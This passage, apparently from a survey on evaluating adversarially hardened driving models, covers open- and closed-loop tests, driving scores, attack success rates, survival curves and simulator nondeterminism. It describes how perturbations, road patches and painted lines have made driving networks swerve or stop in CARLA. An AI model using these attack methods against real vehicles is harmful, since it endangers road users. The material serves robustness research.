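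An attacker can also compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every frame. Wu, Yunas and colleagues compute theirs from a recorded drive, changing it whenever the model's output for an image does not steer toward the chosen side. They need neither the camera image nor the model's gradients during the attack. The fixed perturbation moved the steering much less than a new one for every image did, but it still made the car hard to control at sharp corners, where a push to the left can prevent a right turn. On a straight road, the same push might only shift the car slightly within its lane.

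An attacker who can attack only a few frames will therefore choose a critical moment. Wu, Lou and colleagues studied a car overtaking six slower vehicles on a simulated freeway, with an attacker who alters the steering commands instead of the images. They count a moment as critical when the attacked car is within 60° of the line that runs straight out from the side of another vehicle, because a small steering error there can cause a side collision. Their trained attacker, which chooses both timing and direction, did much better than one that applies random pushes during a random 2.5-second window and one that applies random pushes at the critical moments. At every attack budget, a version that used only motion sensors did worse than one with a camera, partly because it had more difficulty detecting when the cars were side by side.

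The baseline and the hardened model need the same attack schedule. If the baseline is attacked continuously and the hardened model only every fourth frame, even two identical models would show very different deviations. The starting conditions must match too. *D4+* (2025) distinguishes attacks that begin at a steady target speed from attacks that begin with the vehicles at rest. The offset grows with the square of the speed, so the same perturbed frames produce a much smaller offset in a car that has just started moving.

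Two cars can follow the same attack schedule even if the attacks fall on different frame numbers. The hardened car may drive more slowly or take a different line, so a burst at frame 100 could hit the baseline in a bend and the hardened car on the straight before it. A rule based on position, such as "from 10 metres before the bend", or on nearby traffic solves that problem.

The two models may be most vulnerable at different moments, even at the same place. The baseline might be easiest to mislead on entering a bend, where the lane markings curve away, while the hardened model might fail later, when it has to correct a poor path. A burst timed for the baseline's worst moment favours the hardened model when reused on it, just as perturbations computed on the baseline do. The number of attacked frames works like an attack budget, and choosing which frames to attack is part of the search. The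 evaluator should therefore use bursts of the same length on both models, try the same set of starting points on each, and keep each model's worst result.

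## Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the baseline and hardened models receive the same recorded images, each paired with a human driver's steering angle. Any difference between the models' outputs comes from the models or from the perturbations made for each one. However, the recording does not show what a model's mistakes would have led to.

In a closed-loop test, the two models see the same image only at the start. Suppose that after one second an attack has pushed the baseline's car 0.7 metres to the left, while the hardened model's car is still in the middle of the lane. The baseline should steer right and the hardened model straight, so outputs of 3° and 0° could both be correct. No human drove from either position, so there is no recorded steering angle to check them against. The evaluator has to compare outcomes instead, such as whether each car left its lane,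 hit something or finished the route.

*BLUE* (2026), a study of vision-language driving models, points out that open-loop tests hide errors that would compound in real driving. These tests can also exaggerate an error. A model that steers too far left in one frame might correct itself once its camera shows the lane shifting, but a recording doesn't change in response to the model's steering.

Some benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, fall between open-loop and closed-loop tests. NAVSIM, the source of the collision rates in *Off the Rails*, takes a planner's path from a recorded scene and simulates a few seconds of driving along it. The other road users keep to the recording whatever the car does. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) note in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that this limits how well NAVSIM can represent compounding errors and interaction with other drivers. A car that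 replans several times a second could crash more or less often than those rates suggest.

### Ground truth away from the recorded path

In closed-loop tests, an evaluator can compare the car's position with the lane centre, its steering with that of a simulator expert, or its whole run with a clean run of the same route.

The lane centre is the simplest reference and does not depend on either model. Sahu and colleagues define lane deviation as

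$$L_{\mathrm{dev}}=|(p-w)\cdot n|,$$

where $p$ is the car's position, $w$ is the corresponding point on the lane centre and $n$ is a unit vector pointing across the lane. This works well for lane keeping, but it ignores speed and penalizes a car that rightly leaves the centre to pass a parked van. Human drivers don't follow the centre exactly either. For their per-frame measure, Sato and Chen therefore had a simulated car follow the human's path, using the controller and vehicle model from the test, and treated the resulting smoother path as the lane centre.

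A simulator expert is a driving program that reads the exact map and the positions of all road users from the simulator, so an attack on the camera can't mislead it. It can supply a steering angle wherever the attacked car is, which makes it the closest substitute for $y^*$. But experts make mistakes too. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a driving score of 97.02 out of 100 for an expert called PDM-Lite on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 routes. The driving models the paper lists score about 85 to 87.

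A model can also disagree with the expert without being wrong. If the expert moves into the left lane and the model into the right, both choices may be safe. Experts have habits, such as always driving at a certain speed on straight roads, and a model trained to imitate one expert will look worse when judged against another. The baseline and the hardened model should therefore be trained to imitate the same expert.

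A clean run provides a reference for any quantity, including speed and travel time, but it has the same weakness as steering deviation: it leaves out whatever the model does wrong without an attack. In Sahu and colleagues' clean run, the agent Interfuser made so many needless stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. In three of their nine tests with electromagnetic interference, it finished the route without an infraction. Judged against the clean run, the interference improved its driving. (Chance differences between runs may explain part of this.)

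### How well open-loop error predicts driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) directly tested the connection between open-loop and closed-loop results in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, varying the training data, network depth, loss and other settings, and evaluated each network at several stages of training. The networks controlled only the steering, and an expert controlled the throttle and brake. Each closed-loop evaluation was 25 attempts to reach a destination in traffic.

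The table shows how strongly several open-loop measures correlated with the share of successful attempts. It covers a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training, and excludes the half of the networks that did worse on the open-loop measure.

| Open-loop measure | Test images | Correlation with success (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
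| Mean squared error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Thresholded relative error | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Quantized classification error | Front camera | 0.65 |

Thresholded relative error is the share of images on which the error exceeds a set fraction of the correct angle, such as a tenth. Quantized classification error is the number of mismatches after each angle is reduced to left, straight or right.

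A correlation of 0.39 means mean squared error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success rates in a linear fit. Leaving out the worse half of the networks narrows the range of errors, which tends to lower the correlation. But the better half is the relevant group for anyone choosing between two models that both drive reasonably well.

The side cameras faced 30° to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees after turning off course. Adding them raised the correlation to 0.77, which suggests that ordinary open-loop tests fall short largely because they don't measure a model's ability to recover. An evaluator could also attack both models on these images, using the steering that would bring the car back on course as ground truth.

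Codevilla and colleagues also expected persistent errors to one side to matter most, so they added up signed errors over several frames and weighted them by speed. This did not improve the correlation, possibly because town driving often fails at junctions, where a single wrong turn matters more than gradual drift. Projecting a lateral offset from recorded errors is probably more useful on a highway than in town.

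The study examined two networks with similar open-loop errors. Model 1, trained with squared error on front-camera images, could drive straight for a while but crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Model 2, trained with absolute error on images from three cameras, completed most of its trials. Their steering plots look much alike, except that Model 1 made a large, brief error in a turn, which an average over a long recording hides.

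In the full results from Codevilla and colleagues, two networks had the same mean squared error of 0.0066 in the unseen town, but one completed 4% of its attempts and the other 56%. In the training town, a network with an error of 0.0012 succeeded in 96% of attempts, while one with less than half that error succeeded in 60%. Across 12 groups of networks, the one with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in only six groups, while the one with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best driver in ten.

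### The 2025 study

Aich and colleagues revisited the question with a newer model and harder routes. They created 82 variants of the driving agent Transfuser by changing its sensors, image network and training length, and by using dropout to randomly switch off 10% to 30% of its units during the test. They ran the closed-loop test on Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres, and used CARLA's driving score as the main measure.

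The measures that worked best in 2018 did worse here. Thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, and quantized classification error only 0.22. Final displacement error (FDE) did better than either. Aich and colleagues suspect the older measures looked good in 2018 because that test used a simple town and ignored collisions and other infractions.

They propose an uncertainty-weighted error, which gives more weight to images on which the model is unsure:

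$$\mathrm{UWE}=\sum_t \beta_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(a_i,\hat a_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the expert's action on image $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the model's action, and each $L_t$ is an ordinary error measure, such as absolute or squared error. The uncertainty $u_i$ is the variance of the model's outputs over several runs on the same image with dropout. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the uncertainty matters, and the weights $\beta_t$ combine the error measures.

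The new measure reached a correlation of 0.69, which is 0.08 above the best earlier one. Replacing dropout with an ensemble of models raised it to 0.80. When Aich and colleagues took the uncertainty from a single model and used it for every variant, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on the model. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend much on dropout having both created some of the weaker variants and supplied the uncertainty. Aich and colleagues also optimized the weights $\beta_t$, and if they did so on the same 82 variants, some of the improvement may not carry over to other models.

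In tests on small remote-controlled cars, the measure did well on short routes with staged events, but on a longer outdoor route the plain mean absolute error of steering and throttle correlated better with the driving score.

Comparing a baseline with a hardened model needs the same source of uncertainty for both. If each model's error is weighted by its own uncertainty, a model that is confidently wrong gets a low error. In the extreme case, a model that outputs 0 for every image has no variance in its outputs, so its uncertainty-weighted error is zero, the best possible.

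### Attacked images may behave differently

Neither correlation study tested its models under attack or included hardened models, so the results may not hold for attacked inputs. Attacks could weaken or strengthen the correlation between open-loop error and driving performance.

Sato and Chen's study of lane detectors includes both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It calculated correlations across scenarios for one detector at a time, rather than across models. On clean images, detection accuracy was clearly linked to good driving (correlations of −0.57 to −0.65 with distance from the lane centre), but the link almost disappeared under attack. In a supplement to the study, Sato (2022) reports that the link was again not statistically significant after additional training of the detectors. The extra training generally kept the cars closer to the lane centre in clean driving but let them stray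 further under attack.

Their per-frame simulation, by contrast, predicted closed-loop deviation better under attack than in clean driving. Sato and Chen explain that an attacked car generally moves in the direction the attacker chose, whereas in clean driving it wobbles around the centre, and the direction of its largest deviation depends on where it started. An open-loop measure that includes the car's motion may therefore be more useful under attack than correlations from clean driving suggest.

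### Route completion, infractions and the driving score

Closed-loop studies in CARLA usually report three linked measures. Let $l_R$ be the length of the route and $l_A$ the distance that the agent completes before it gets stuck or runs out of time. Let $n_j$ be the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ the penalty factor for that type. Then

$$R=100\,\frac{l_A}{l_R},\qquad P=\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},\qquad \mathrm{DS}=R\times P,$$

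where $R$ is route completion in percent, $P$ is the infraction penalty and DS is the driving score. Sahu and colleagues list these factors:

| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

In one test, an attack added ghost objects to every eleventh frame, with a budget of 8 in the L-infinity norm. Interfuser completed the whole route with a penalty of 0.42, giving a driving score of 100 × 0.42 = 42. The penalty is consistent with one vehicle collision and one red-light violation, since 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The overall score for several routes is the average of their individual scores, which can differ from average completion multiplied by average penalty.

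A high $P$ can be misleading on its own, because a car that doesn't move commits no infractions. Under severe electromagnetic interference in every frame, Transfuser drove about 3 metres (0.263%) of a 1,130-metre route and had a perfect penalty factor of 1.0. The combined score avoids this problem but can still reward stopping early. Interfuser's clean run scored 74.24 because it timed out without an infraction. If it had finished the route but hit one vehicle, it would have scored 60. A study should therefore report all three measures, and preferably the number of each type of infraction.

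Lane deviation adds information that the driving score lacks, but it can't replace the score. Transfuser scored 18 in one run even though its lane deviation was smaller than in the clean run. Its penalty of 0.18 matches one collision with a pedestrian and two with vehicles, all of which can happen while the car is in the centre of its lane.

Other closed-loop measures also conflict with one another. Among Codevilla and colleagues' networks, average distance covered toward the goal correlated at 0.80 with success rate, but only at 0.44 with distance driven between infractions. A hardened model that drives more cautiously could do better on one of these measures and worse on another.

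Scores also depend on whether the models were trained on the test roads. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* warns that Bench2Drive uses a town from the models' training data. One of Codevilla and colleagues' networks succeeded in 76% of attempts in its training town but only 4% in an unseen town. A test on familiar roads could therefore miss any effect of hardening on how well a model generalizes.

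### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that meet a failure criterion:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{attacked cases that meet the criterion}}{\text{all attacked cases}}.$$

The same name covers very different events. Deng and colleagues counted recorded images on which the steering output moved by more than 0.3. Wong and colleagues judged their attacks by whether the car failed to complete its route or left its lane. In *Off the Rails*, the DERAIL attack had a success rate of 100% on all four planners, but collision rates of only 25.8% to 50.7%. A success rate means little without its criterion. (It also gives no indication of how quickly a failure occurs, which time to failure measures.)

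Some studies count only cases in which the model succeeds without an attack, which can make a model that drives badly look more robust than it is. Suppose a baseline never leaves its lane in 100 clean runs but leaves it in 30 of 100 attacked runs. A hardened model leaves its lane in 20 clean runs, and under attack it fails in the same 20 and 10 more. Both models fail in 30 attacked runs. But if the runs that failed without an attack are excluded, the attack success rate is 30% against the baseline and only 12.5% against the hardened model (10 of the remaining 80 runs). Studies need to report the clean failure rate, measured by the same criterion, whether or not they exclude those runs.

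### Comparing models and comparing agents

Wong and colleagues tried to steer two CARLA agents, TCP and NEAT, off course. They also tried to stop both agents and a third, Rails, which outputs control commands directly.

Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. For TCP and NEAT, Wong and colleagues optimized the patch to shrink the planned path, because the controller derives the car's speed from the spacing of the path's points. Against TCP, a patch of random noise and a patch optimized without accounting for the simulator's lighting both failed. A patch optimized with the lighting taken into account stopped the car in all three trials.

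Steering attacks were much harder than the stopping attack because of the GPS rule. Wong and colleagues calculate that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the test town. The rule checks only the direction of a path, so it would not reject the overly short path used in the stopping attack.

NEAT's controller probably kept the car in its lane when the GPS rule was off, but it does not block every bad direction. When Wong and colleagues switched off the rule and replaced the model's planned direction with a constant turn, the controller passed it on and the car left the lane. A stronger or longer-lasting patch might therefore get past the controller.

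*RobustE2E* reaches the opposite conclusion, that driving systems amplify a model's lack of robustness because errors accumulate across components. Its closed-loop tests included JetBot, a small robot car whose network outputs a target position that software converts into control signals. The two findings are compatible because the effect of a bad output depends on the rest of the agent, and JetBot's direct conversion is less likely to catch one than a GPS check.

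A comparison must therefore state whether it is between models or between complete agents. These invented results show how much the answer can differ:

| Lane departures in 100 attacked runs | GPS rule off | GPS rule on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 5 |
| Hardened model | 20 | 4 |

Hardening greatly improves the model, preventing 40 departures when the rule is off. A passenger driven by this agent would benefit much less, because hardening prevents only one departure when the rule is on.

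To compare models, the evaluator should replace only the model and keep the sensors, controller, speed control and rules the same. Otherwise, the hardened model may get credit for a better controller. Sahu and colleagues set out to compare agents, so their results are a limited guide to the models inside them. They attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, but Interfuser and Transfuser also contain different networks, so the scores alone can't confirm this. Running Interfuser with the safety controller switched off would test their explanation.

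The problem is greater for vision-language driving systems, which combine an image encoder, a language model and a way of turning the result into motion. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests several such systems against adversarial patches in closed-loop CARLA runs. To make the comparison fairer, it limits the test to camera-only systems and attacks them with a black-box method that estimates gradients from repeated queries. Because it compares architectures, it can't isolate the effect of hardening. An evaluator could do that by hardening the image encoder of one system and leaving everything else unchanged.

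### Four lane detectors with one controller

The 2022 workshop version of *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* was an early attempt at a fair closed-loop comparison. Sato and Chen connected four lane detectors to the same openpilot steering controller and simulated 20 recorded highway drives, with one attack to the left and one to the right in each. They kept the highway criterion, a deviation of 0.735 metres within 2.5 seconds, and counted deviations to either side.

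They made three new attacks for each detector, all designed to shift the apparent centre of the road. The attacks were a road patch optimized with the detector's gradients, a similar patch optimized through queries alone, and a white line painted on the road. They also tried every attack on the other detectors. The last column of the table shows the highest success rate among painted lines made for any of the four detectors.

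| Detector | Clean failures | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Painted line | Painted line, best of all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 20% | 98% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| SCNN | 30% | 98% | 75% | 70% | 83% |
| UltraFast | 25% | 90% | 48% | 93% | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet | 5% | 78% | 43% | 48% | 90% |

Of the detectors Sato and Chen compare, PolyLaneNet is the least accurate on the standard open-loop lane detection benchmark, at 88.6% against about 96% for the others. But in closed-loop tests without an attack, it fails least often, straying too far from the human driver's path in only one of 20 drives. Sato and Chen conclude that it is also the most robust detector, and see a typical trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In these results, the trade-off appears only when performance without an attack is measured by the open-loop score instead of by driving.

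PolyLaneNet's advantage is also less certain than the attacks optimized for it suggest. Lines optimized for PolyLaneNet succeeded in 48% of cases, but lines optimized for LaneATT succeeded against it in 90%, so optimizing for PolyLaneNet directly had missed much more effective lines. When each detector is tested against the set of painted lines that succeeds most often against it, SCNN is slightly more resistant than PolyLaneNet. Sato and Chen acknowledge this weakness and suggest that attacks are harder to generate for PolyLaneNet.

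None of the four detectors was hardened, but the design would work for comparing a baseline with a hardened model because it keeps the controller fixed, computes attacks for each model and reports clean failures. Its flaw is that it measures attack success against the model's own clean path but clean failure against the human's path. If the clean path is already 0.7 metres to the right of the human's and an attack pushes the car 0.8 metres left, the attack counts as a success even though the car ends up only 0.1 metres from the human's path.

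### A hardened steering module in both tests

Kimia Dinashi's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (2026), compares a baseline with a hardened model in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The thesis uses a CARLA agent made of two networks. A lane detector marks the lane in the camera image, and a steering network calculates the steering angle from the image and the marked lane.

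Dinashi attacked the two networks separately, using white-box FGSM and PGD with L-infinity budgets. In a further test, Dinashi also gave the steering network the image perturbed to fool the lane detector. This test is the most realistic for an attacker who tampers with a camera shared by both networks. Separate attacks require more access to the software, but they show which network caused a failure.

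The steering network was the main weak point. Attacks on it quickly caused the agent to fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger budgets to do similar damage. A likely reason is that the steering network also receives the camera image, so it can partly compensate when the lane detector marks the lane badly.

In the open-loop test, the attacks increased the baseline's steering error by orders of magnitude, while random noise of the same size had a negligible effect. Dinashi then applied adversarial training to the steering network alone. The hardened network was much less sensitive to gradient-based attacks, and its closed-loop results, measured by attack success rate and time to failure, improved consistently.

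Hardening only one network makes the cause of the improvement clearer than replacing the whole agent would. The agreement between the two tests also fits the agent's design. The steering network produces the angle itself, and the thesis abstract describes no GPS rule that could override it.

The result is therefore good evidence that hardening can help a lane-keeping agent, but not of how much it helps. The university has embargoed the full thesis for two years from April 2026, and the public abstract gives no attack budgets, failure rates or clean driving results for either model.

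## Test duration and number of runs

Dinashi reported time to failure as well as the attack success rate. Time to failure is the time from the start of an attack to a predefined failure, such as leaving the lane. Tests have limited length, so some runs end while the car is still driving properly. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the evaluator knows only that failure would have come after the test ended.

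These invented results show five attacked runs of each model:

| Time to failure | Baseline | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 6 s | 8 s |
| Run 2 | 18 s | 31 s |
| Run 3 | 27 s | over 60 s |
| Run 4 | 39 s | over 60 s |
| Run 5 | 55 s | over 60 s |
| Failures within 10 s | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Failures within 60 s | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average of the failed runs | 29 s | 19.5 s |

The two models perform equally well in a 10-second test, but the hardened one does clearly better in a 60-second test. However, averaging the time to failure over only the failed runs makes the hardened model seem to fail sooner, because this leaves out its three best runs, in which it didn't fail.

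Counting each censored run as 60 seconds gives averages of 29 and 43.8 seconds. These are the average times each car drove without failing during the first minute, and comparing them is fair. They are not average times to failure, which a 60-second test can't measure for the hardened model.

Many closed-loop tests are short. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) uses episodes of 200 steps at 30 frames a second and counts an episode as a success if nothing ends it early, so a car succeeds by lasting 6.7 seconds. That is long enough for an attack like Sato and colleagues' road patches, which usually worked within about a second, but not for a slow drift or a rare encounter at a junction. A very long test can also hide the difference between the two models, because if every car eventually fails, both have a failure rate of 100%.

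### Survival curves

A survival curve avoids the choice of a single duration. It plots the probability that a car is still driving without failure at each time $t$:

$$S(t)=\Pr(T>t),$$

where $T$ is the time to failure. In the example, the baseline's curve falls in five steps and reaches zero at 55 seconds. The hardened model's curve falls to 0.8 at 8 seconds and 0.6 at 31 seconds, then stays level until the data end at 60.

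Runs often end at different times, for instance because some routes are shorter. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each run for as long as it lasted:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of failures at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number of cars still driving just before it. Suppose one of the hardened model's cars had reached its destination after 20 seconds. Only three cars would then have been driving just before the second failure at 31 seconds, so the estimate would be 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53. Treating the short run as lasting the full minute would give 0.6, and discarding it would give 0.5.

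The estimate assumes that runs that ended early would have been as likely to fail later as the others. This is false for a car stuck against a wall, because it can no longer leave its lane. The car hasn't driven safely, so the evaluator should count getting stuck as a failure.

Two survival curves can also cross. A hardened model that drives poorly might fail at the first few bends, then outlast the baseline on the runs that get past them. The length of the test would then determine which model looks better. Plotting separate curves for clean runs from the same starting points would show how many of the early failures were unrelated to the attack.

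### Seconds, frames and metres

A failure rate needs a unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison if one model drives more slowly. In this invented example, each model drives for an hour under attack:

| | Baseline | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Distance | 36 km | 18 km |
| Failures | 6 | 4 |
| Failures per hour | 6 | 4 |
| Failures per 100 km | 17 | 22 |

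The hardened model is safer than the baseline per hour but less safe per kilometre. Distance is usually the better unit for a passenger, whose trip covers a fixed distance. Time is better for an attack that lasts a fixed time, such as a minute of electromagnetic interference.

At a fixed frame rate, measuring a test in frames is equivalent to measuring it in seconds, but the frame count also shows how much of the attack a car receives. If the attacker perturbs every frame, a car driving at half the speed receives twice as many perturbed images over the same stretch of road.

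Measuring test duration in seconds or frames favours a stopped car most. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, Transfuser's most extreme run covered only 3 metres. The simulator declares a car blocked after 180 seconds without progress, so this one must have gone at least 3,600 frames without an infraction. Measured by time, that counts as three minutes of faultless driving, even though a distance of 3 metres provides almost no evidence.

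The driving score counts distance in two ways, because a longer drive earns more route completion but gives the car more opportunities for infractions. Suppose a car always finishes its route of $L$ kilometres and hits other vehicles at random, $\lambda$ times per kilometre on average. Each collision multiplies its score by 0.6, so the average score is

$$100\,e^{-0.4\lambda L}.$$

| Collisions per km | Average score, 150 m route | Average score, 1.5 km route |
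|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 74 |

Halving the collision rate raises the score by 3 points on the short route and 19 on the long one. These lengths are typical of two CARLA benchmarks, Bench2Drive and Longest6 respectively. At five collisions per kilometre, a car that stopped 500 metres into the long route would average 12 points, more than the 5 it would average by finishing. Real infractions cluster around difficult events rather than occurring at a constant rate.

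An agent can also lose points for stopping when stopping is the right decision. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, narrowed the gap between two parked cars until an agent could not safely pass. In the 12 runs with a blocked gap, a rule-based expert stopped every time and averaged a driving score of 37.8. The agent SimLingo hit the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2. Another agent also hit them in all 12 runs but averaged 36.1, slightly below the expert.

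Driving scores also depend on how the protocol treats slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under a protocol that multiplies the score by 0.7 for each failure to keep up a minimum speed, and 73.86 under one that reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. If hardening makes a model more cautious, the choice of protocol could determine whether its driving appears to have become worse.

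### Two agents on one route

Sahu and colleagues tested Transfuser and Interfuser, as released by their developers, on a single 1,130-metre route through dense traffic. The simulation ran at 20 steps a second and waited for the agent's response at each step. The attacks, which changed only the camera images, were Poltergeist's blur, ESIA's electromagnetic interference at three levels of severity, and SNAL, which adds ghost objects within an L-infinity budget of 4 or 8.

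Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.24. Under attack, their driving scores were:

| Attack | Transfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | Interfuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.5 | 26 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, budget 4 | 23 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, budget 8 | 5.4 | 22 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
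| Interference, low | 13 | 13 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Interference, medium | 70 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.26 | 100 | 22 | 60 | 13 | 100 |

In the main result, driving scores fell by up to 99%. Blurring every frame had the clearest effect. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights in the 65% of the route it completed, and Interfuser spent 45% of its drive outside its lane and completed only 9% of the route. Failures this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Both agents' scores also rose steadily as the blur became less frequent.

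The other attacks show no such pattern. Under severe interference, Transfuser scored 100 when the attack hit every fourth frame but only 22 when it hit every eleventh. Ghost objects with a budget of 4 did far more damage when they appeared in every fourth frame than when they appeared in every frame. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the interference tests, well above its clean score.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that ghost objects and interference do harm when they happen to cover something important in the scene, such as another car. A sparse attack that hits at a critical moment could then do more damage than a frequent one that misses such moments. They also say in their supplement that the simulation involves some randomness and that a small change in one control command can alter the behaviour of surrounding traffic, so they rely on broad measures such as infractions and route completion.

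However, those measures are sensitive to chance. A single collision with a vehicle lowers a perfect score from 100 to 60. For each setting, the study reports one score and one whole-number count of each type of infraction, which is consistent with a single run.

Interfuser's nine runs under interference had 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4 infractions, an average of about 1.1 per run. If severity and attack interval made no difference and infractions occurred independently, chance alone would produce about three runs in nine with no infractions, and there would be about a one in five chance that at least one of the nine runs had four or more. These results are therefore no evidence that any setting was worse than another.

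Repeated runs could separate the two explanations. Replaying one saved sequence of interference patterns many times would show how much the simulator and traffic vary on their own. Drawing new patterns, or starting the attack a few frames later, would then show how much timing and position matter. If Transfuser still did worse on average with every eleventh frame attacked than with every fourth, across many patterns and several routes, the unexpected order would be real.

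The clean runs most need repeating, because every attacked score is compared with them. Interfuser ran out of time in its clean run but finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs. Ten more clean runs would show whether its clean score of 74.24 is typical or low by chance.

### Identical settings, different results

The CARLA developers acknowledged the problem early. CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) describes experiments in the simulator as reproducible "but not entirely deterministic".

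Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how far identical CARLA runs drift apart. They used the same kind of step-by-step simulation as Sahu and colleagues, with steps of 0.05 seconds. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a junction, with no driving model involved, and each of six tests ran 1,000 times. This table gives the largest standard deviation of any car's or pedestrian's position:

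| Test | Without a collision | With a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 3 cm | 31 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian | 7 cm | 59 cm |
| Two pedestrians | almost 0 | almost 0 |

When Chance and colleagues excluded everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at or below 75%, all deviations were under 1 cm. A collision also affected an uninvolved car about five seconds later. In an early check, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm, so ten matching runs do not prove that a simulation is deterministic.

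Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test at the first collision. This works for time to failure, which needs no data after the first failure, but not for the driving score, which also depends on what happens afterwards. Attacks cause collisions, so scores may well vary more across attacked runs than across clean ones.

A difference of a few centimetres in a car's position can change a test result, because the driving model reacts to what its camera shows. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 100 Transfuser tests in CARLA ten times each. In 40 of them, the car passed the lane-keeping requirement in some runs and failed it in others. The result for keeping a safe distance from other vehicles varied between runs in only four tests.

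In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested a newer version, TransFuser++, on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, again with ten runs each. The number of infractions changed between runs on 96 routes (43.6%). The most variable infractions were driving too slowly and hitting other vehicles. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving agent, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results.

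They also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs falls below 10% within 12 seconds. Their measure multiplies the similarities of every observation and action so far, about 480 by then, so even an average similarity of 99.5% at each step would be enough to produce this drop. The changes in infractions are much stronger evidence that the variation matters.

Averaging over many routes reduces this variation but does not remove it. The *FAQ* of LEAD, a project that publishes trained CARLA models, estimates that repeated evaluations of the same model typically differ by 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and 5 to 7 on Longest6. A hardened model that scores 2 points below the baseline in one Bench2Drive evaluation may therefore be no worse.

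### Frames, runs and training seeds

Sahu and colleagues report Transfuser's clean lane deviation as 0.23 ± 0.26 metres. The 0.26 describes how much the deviation varied between frames of one drive, so it does not show how much the average would differ on another drive.

The frames of one drive are not independent samples, because a car that is 0.5 metres from the lane centre now will be in nearly the same position a twentieth of a second later. If the correlation between neighbouring frames is $\rho$ and it fades geometrically with distance in time, then $n$ frames determine the average about as well as

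$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho=0.99$, a three-minute drive at 20 frames a second has 3,600 frames but is worth only about 18 independent measurements. Even those 18 share one route and one set of traffic, so they can't show how the model drives elsewhere.

Training also introduces chance, because it starts from random weights and presents the images in random order. A number called the training seed controls both. *MOVER* (2026) reports Bench2Drive scores of 89.52, 87.41 and 89.25 for three versions of one driving model that differ only in this seed. If a developer hardened the model once and compared it with one baseline, a loss of 2 points could come from the hardening, the training seed or the simulator.

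More runs of the same two networks would not settle this. If the standard deviation is $\sigma_s$ between training seeds and $\sigma_r$ between runs of one network, then with $S$ seeds and $R$ runs of each, the average score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{SR}}.$$

If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s=2$ points between training seeds and $\sigma_r=3$ points between runs of the same network, running one network 100 times gives a standard error of 2.0. Running five networks with different seeds three times each gives 1.2, with only 15 runs in total. A claim about hardening as a method therefore requires several seeds. A company choosing between two finished networks only needs to run those two many times.

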